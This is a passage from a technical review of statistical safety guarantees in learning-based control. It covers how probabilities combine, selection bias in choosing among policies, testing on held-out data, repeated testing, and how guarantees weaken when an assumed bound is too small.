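Wabersich and Zeilinger's safety filter uses the same formula as Koller and colleagues, but its probability refers to the plant's unknown parameters. They add that the method could use a Gaussian process with a norm bound, and the probability would then come from the measurement noise. The two meanings are easy to confuse. For example, Scampicchio and colleagues, in their review, write norm-based bounds with the probability "associated with the posterior Gaussian process", although such bounds treat the function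 as fixed.

A probability over plants has the advantage of taking the data as given. A guarantee over the noise describes how often the procedure works across all the data sets it might have received, and an engineer with an unlucky data set can't tell that it is unlucky. But the probability over plants is only as reliable as the prior, and data from one plant can't show whether the prior correctly describes plants in general.

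### Combining two probabilities

Many controllers depend on both a learned error bound and a random disturbance. Suppose the error bound fails with probability 5%, and when it holds, a run violates the constraints with probability at most 1%. The union bound gives

$$P(\text{violation})\le P(\text{bound fails})+P(\text{violation while the bound holds})\le 0.05+0.01.$$

A run is therefore safe with probability at least 94%, whether or not the two events are independent.

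This figure averages over data sets, but the engineer trains the controller on only one. If that data set gives a correct error bound, at most 1% of runs fail, but if the bound is wrong, every run might fail, and repeating the run doesn't correct it. Stating the two probabilities separately is therefore more informative: with 95% confidence, the data produce a controller that is safe in at least 99% of runs.

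Petsagkourakis and colleagues state their result in this form, with a confidence level of $1-\epsilon$ from the Clopper–Pearson bound. The policy's true success rate is fixed, and the confidence level refers to the random sample of simulated runs used to estimate it. If the true rate is below the target, the test passes the policy with probability at most $\epsilon$.

If a theorem bounds only the average violation rate over data sets, Markov's inequality still gives a weaker two-level statement. For example, if the average is 1%, at most one data set in ten can have a violation rate of 10% or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1%.

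The safety test that Chittepu and colleagues run on reserved data limits the probability of returning an unsafe model to $\delta$, but this doesn't mean that a returned model is safe with probability $1-\delta$. Suppose $\delta=10\%$ and 100 teams each test one candidate, of which 90 are unsafe and ten are safe. If each unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing and each safe one has an 80% chance, nine unsafe and eight safe models pass on average. More than half of the returned models are then unsafe, even though the test meets its guarantee.

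### Why the best estimate is too good

There is a short proof that the lowest of several cost estimates tends to be too low. Let $\hat g_i$ be an unbiased estimate of the true cost $g_i$ of policy $i$. The lowest estimate can't be higher than any particular one, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\min_i\hat g_i\big]\le\min_i\mathbb E[\hat g_i]=\min_i g_i.$$

The chosen policy costs at least $\min_i g_i$, so its estimated cost is too low on average even though each estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this from Jensen's inequality for decisions that minimise an average over data. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in decision analysis, where it leads to disappointment after the decision.

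The table shows how large the effect can be. All the policies have the same true cost, and the cost estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A pointwise margin has a 95% probability of covering the error for one policy chosen in advance, while a simultaneous margin has the same probability of covering the errors for all the policies at once.

| Candidate policies | Average error of the lowest estimate | Pointwise margin | Chance that the pointwise margin is too small for the chosen policy | Simultaneous margin |
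|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 5% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 40% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 99.4% | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.16 | Almost 100% | 0.44 |

With 100 candidates, the pointwise margin is smaller than even the average error. The simultaneous margin is only twice as large, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the errors are correlated, as they often are for similar policies, a smaller margin may be enough.

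Equal true costs are the worst case for this bias. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that paper, replace some wrong simulation results but confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Suppose the true costs of the 100 policies are themselves Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. The average error of the lowest estimate is then

$$2.51\times\frac{0.1^2}{\sqrt{s^2+0.1^2}},$$

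which is 0.25 for $s=0$, 0.18 for $s=0.1$ and 0.08 for $s=0.3$. When one policy is clearly the cheapest, noise has little influence on the choice.

In constrained learning, however, the optimiser usually maximises reward within the budget, which brings it close to the limit. Suppose 100 high-reward policies all exceed the budget very slightly. With the pointwise margin, each has nearly a 5% chance of appearing admissible, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%. If that happens and the safe policies earn less, the optimiser will choose an unsafe one. The simultaneous margin reduces the chance that any of the 100 appears admissible to 5%.

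A policy network has infinitely many possible settings, so the bound has to be uniform, holding for all settings at once. Koller and colleagues assume valid intervals only at a finite number of arbitrary inputs per time step, but their proof applies the intervals to the states of a planned trajectory, which depends on the data. The assumption would be too weak if the inputs had to be fixed before the data arrived. Their Gaussian-process lemma avoids this problem because it covers all inputs at once.

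### Testing on data that played no part in the choice

High accuracy on the training data doesn't prevent the selection effect, because an optimiser can still exploit the model's errors (*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, 2025). *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes the problem as worst with a moderate amount of data, when the model looks accurate and well calibrated but there isn't enough data for a precise check that doesn't use the model.

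Engineers with a good simulator and a slow plant often face this situation. If a policy succeeds in 99.9% of simulated batches but only 95% of real ones, it still has a 23% chance of passing 29 real batches in a row. The simulated figure looks far more precise, and the real batches may not show that it is too high.

The usual remedy is to set aside some data for testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) uses this data to test a single candidate policy once. During training, the algorithm searches for a policy that is predicted to pass. *SNPL* (2025) describes a version for several objectives, which returns to the existing policy if the candidate fails on any of the quantities it must protect.

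When the data are noisy, a good policy may fail the test, and if it was the only candidate, the system stays unchanged. *CSPI-MT* (2024) therefore tests several candidates with simultaneous confidence bounds. With four candidates and a total error of 5%, for example, the union bound limits each test's error to 1.25%. This raises the margin from 1.64 to 2.24 standard errors, but the engineer has four chances of finding a policy that passes.

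Splitting the data for the model alone doesn't solve the problem. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation* (2026) examines cross-fitting, in which a model predicts outcomes only for data it wasn't trained on. If the policy was still optimised on all the data, the evaluation reuses the noise that influenced the choice of policy. Training a new policy for each split avoids this, but the result is the average value of the learning procedure, and an engineer who deploys one policy needs a test of that policy.

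A tuning rule that Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest for their safety filter has the same weakness. The engineer lowers the tolerated model error until every simulated run satisfies the tightened constraints, and so uses the same runs to choose the final setting and to confirm it.

### Data chosen by the learner

A learner that chooses its own measurements can bias even a simple average. Suppose an action has a true cost of 0.5, and each measurement has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A learner measures the cost once and abandons the action if the result is above 0.5. Otherwise it takes a second measurement and uses the average. The second measurement reduces errors that were too low, but errors that were too high remain, so the final estimate is too high by about 0.02 on average and the learner is too cautious.

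An engineer who takes a second measurement only after an unfavourable result makes the opposite error. The estimate is 0.02 too low on average, and a margin that ignores the stopping rule is too small.

The norm-based bounds for Gaussian processes hold even if the learner chooses each input after seeing all earlier results, as long as the noise in the next measurement is still unpredictable. But if measurements are discarded because of their values, such as when the largest errors are removed as outliers, the remaining noise no longer meets the theorem's assumptions.

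### Updating the estimate again and again

The chance of accepting an unsafe policy at least once grows with the number of updates. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) describes an algorithm that repeatedly updates its policy for a system that changes over time. In each cycle, the algorithm uses new data to find a candidate policy, tests whether the candidate will be better than the current safe policy, and switches only if the candidate passes. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe candidate. If 20 candidates in a row are unsafe and the tests use separate data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

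To limit the total to $\delta$, the engineer can give test number $n$ an error probability of

$$\delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2n^2},$$

because these values add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many tests. For $\delta=5\%$, the first test gets 3% and the twentieth about 0.008%. For a Gaussian estimate, the margin grows from 1.9 to 3.8 standard errors, so late candidates need much more data to pass.

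A fixed multiple of the standard deviation isn't enough to bound the error at every step for a model that keeps learning. When a Gaussian process is measured repeatedly at a single input, the error of its mean, divided by $\sigma$, behaves like a sum of noise terms divided by the square root of their number. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this ratio eventually exceeds any fixed value with probability 1. If the updates never stop, an interval with $\beta=2$ will therefore miss the true value at some point, even at this one input.

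For a bound to stay valid through any number of updates, $\beta$ has to grow with the data, but the increase is small. In the earlier example with $R=\sigma_n=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, eleven measurements at one input gave $\beta\approx B+4.0$, and a thousand give about $B+4.6$. The guarantee still assumes that the plant stays the same, since measurements from before a change come from a different function.

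### Assumptions that data can refute but not confirm

As with the unknown function norm, data can show that an assumed limit on disturbances or slopes is too low, but not that it is high enough.

A disturbance limit can be stated statistically, but confirming it takes a great deal of data. Suppose an engineer wants a 95% chance that no disturbance exceeds the limit during the next 10,000 steps. The probability of exceeding it at each step can then be at most about 0.0005%. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the engineer needs about 600,000 independent measurements, all within the limit.

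The next table compares the main methods. "Plant" means that the guarantee applies to the real system if the assumption holds, even if researchers tested the method only in simulation.

| Method | Main assumption | Random element | Period covered | Model or plant | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust tube (Raković and Mayne) | Every error lies in $W$ | None | All time | Plant | Compare new errors with $W$ |
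| Stochastic predictive control (Hewing) | Known distribution of disturbances | Disturbance | Each step separately | Plant | Compare errors with the distribution, especially large ones |
| SafeMPC (Koller and colleagues) | Norm bound and a safe backup controller | Noise in the training data | All time | Plant | Look for data that require a larger norm |
| LoSBO (Fiedler and colleagues) | Limits on slope and noise | None | Every trial | Plant | Compare measured slopes with the limit |
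| Back-offs (Petsagkourakis and colleagues) | Accurate simulator and fresh test runs | Simulated disturbances, and the sample of runs | One batch | Model | Run new batches on the plant |
| Predictive safety filter (Wabersich and Zeilinger) | Correct model family and prior | Plant parameters, given the data | All time | Plant | Check predictions on new transitions |
| Barrier condition with a Gaussian process (Castañeda and colleagues) | Uniform bound and a valid barrier function | Noise in the training data | As long as some action passes | Plant | Compare predicted and measured changes in $h$ |
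| Reachability with a learned bound (Fisac and colleagues) | The bound holds along the boundary of a safe set | Disturbance function under the prior | All time | Plant | Monitor the bound during operation |
| Sampled check of a neural safe set (Lin and Bansal) | Exact equations and random starting states | Sample of starting states | Simulated horizon | Model | Simulate with disturbances, then test on the plant |
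| Split conformal margin (Xu and colleagues) | Exchangeable errors | Calibration data and the next error | The calibrated predictions | Whichever supplied the data | Count misses under the final policy |
| Learned cost with a reserved test (Chittepu and colleagues) | The cost model measures harm, and test prompts resemble real ones | Test data | Average over prompts | Cost model | Ask people to label new answers |
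| Hull of demonstrations (Lindner and colleagues) | Safe demonstrations and correct features | None, if feature totals are exact | Expected total per run | Plant | Review the demonstrations and features independently |

Counting misses under the final policy is a much more useful test than checking a norm bound, because it measures the quantity that the conformal guarantee concerns. Measurements can test a norm bound only indirectly, since a function can agree with all of them and still have a large peak between them.

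### When the bound is too small

A norm bound that is slightly too small doesn't always make the guarantee worthless. For example, with eleven measurements at one input and a norm bound of $B=1$, the formula from Jagdt and colleagues gives $\beta\approx5.03$ for a guaranteed probability of 99%. If the true norm is larger, one can insert it into the formula, keep $\beta$ the same and solve for $\delta$.

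| True norm | Probability the formula still guarantees |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% |
| 1.5 | 93% |
| 2.0 | 66% |
| Above 2.38 | None |

The guarantee weakens gradually and then disappears. The controller may still be safe after that, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

Strict chance constraints are especially sensitive to errors in the estimated spread. If an engineer underestimates a Gaussian standard deviation by 20%, a margin meant to limit violations to 5% allows 9.4%, while one meant to limit them to 0.1% allows 0.67%, almost seven times the target.

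The physical consequences depend on whether the controller can still recover. In the scalar example, a disturbance of 0.15 instead of 0.10 took the state only 0.1 beyond its limit. Now consider an unstable system with the same actuator:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad |u_t|\le0.5.$$

If the disturbance never exceeds 0.10, full control can hold the state at 2.0, because $1.2\times2.0-0.5+0.10=2.0$. With a constant disturbance of 0.15, the state rises to 2.05 after one step and 3.3 after ten, and keeps growing. The error in the bound is the same in both systems, but here the actuator is already at its limit and can't offset the extra disturbance.
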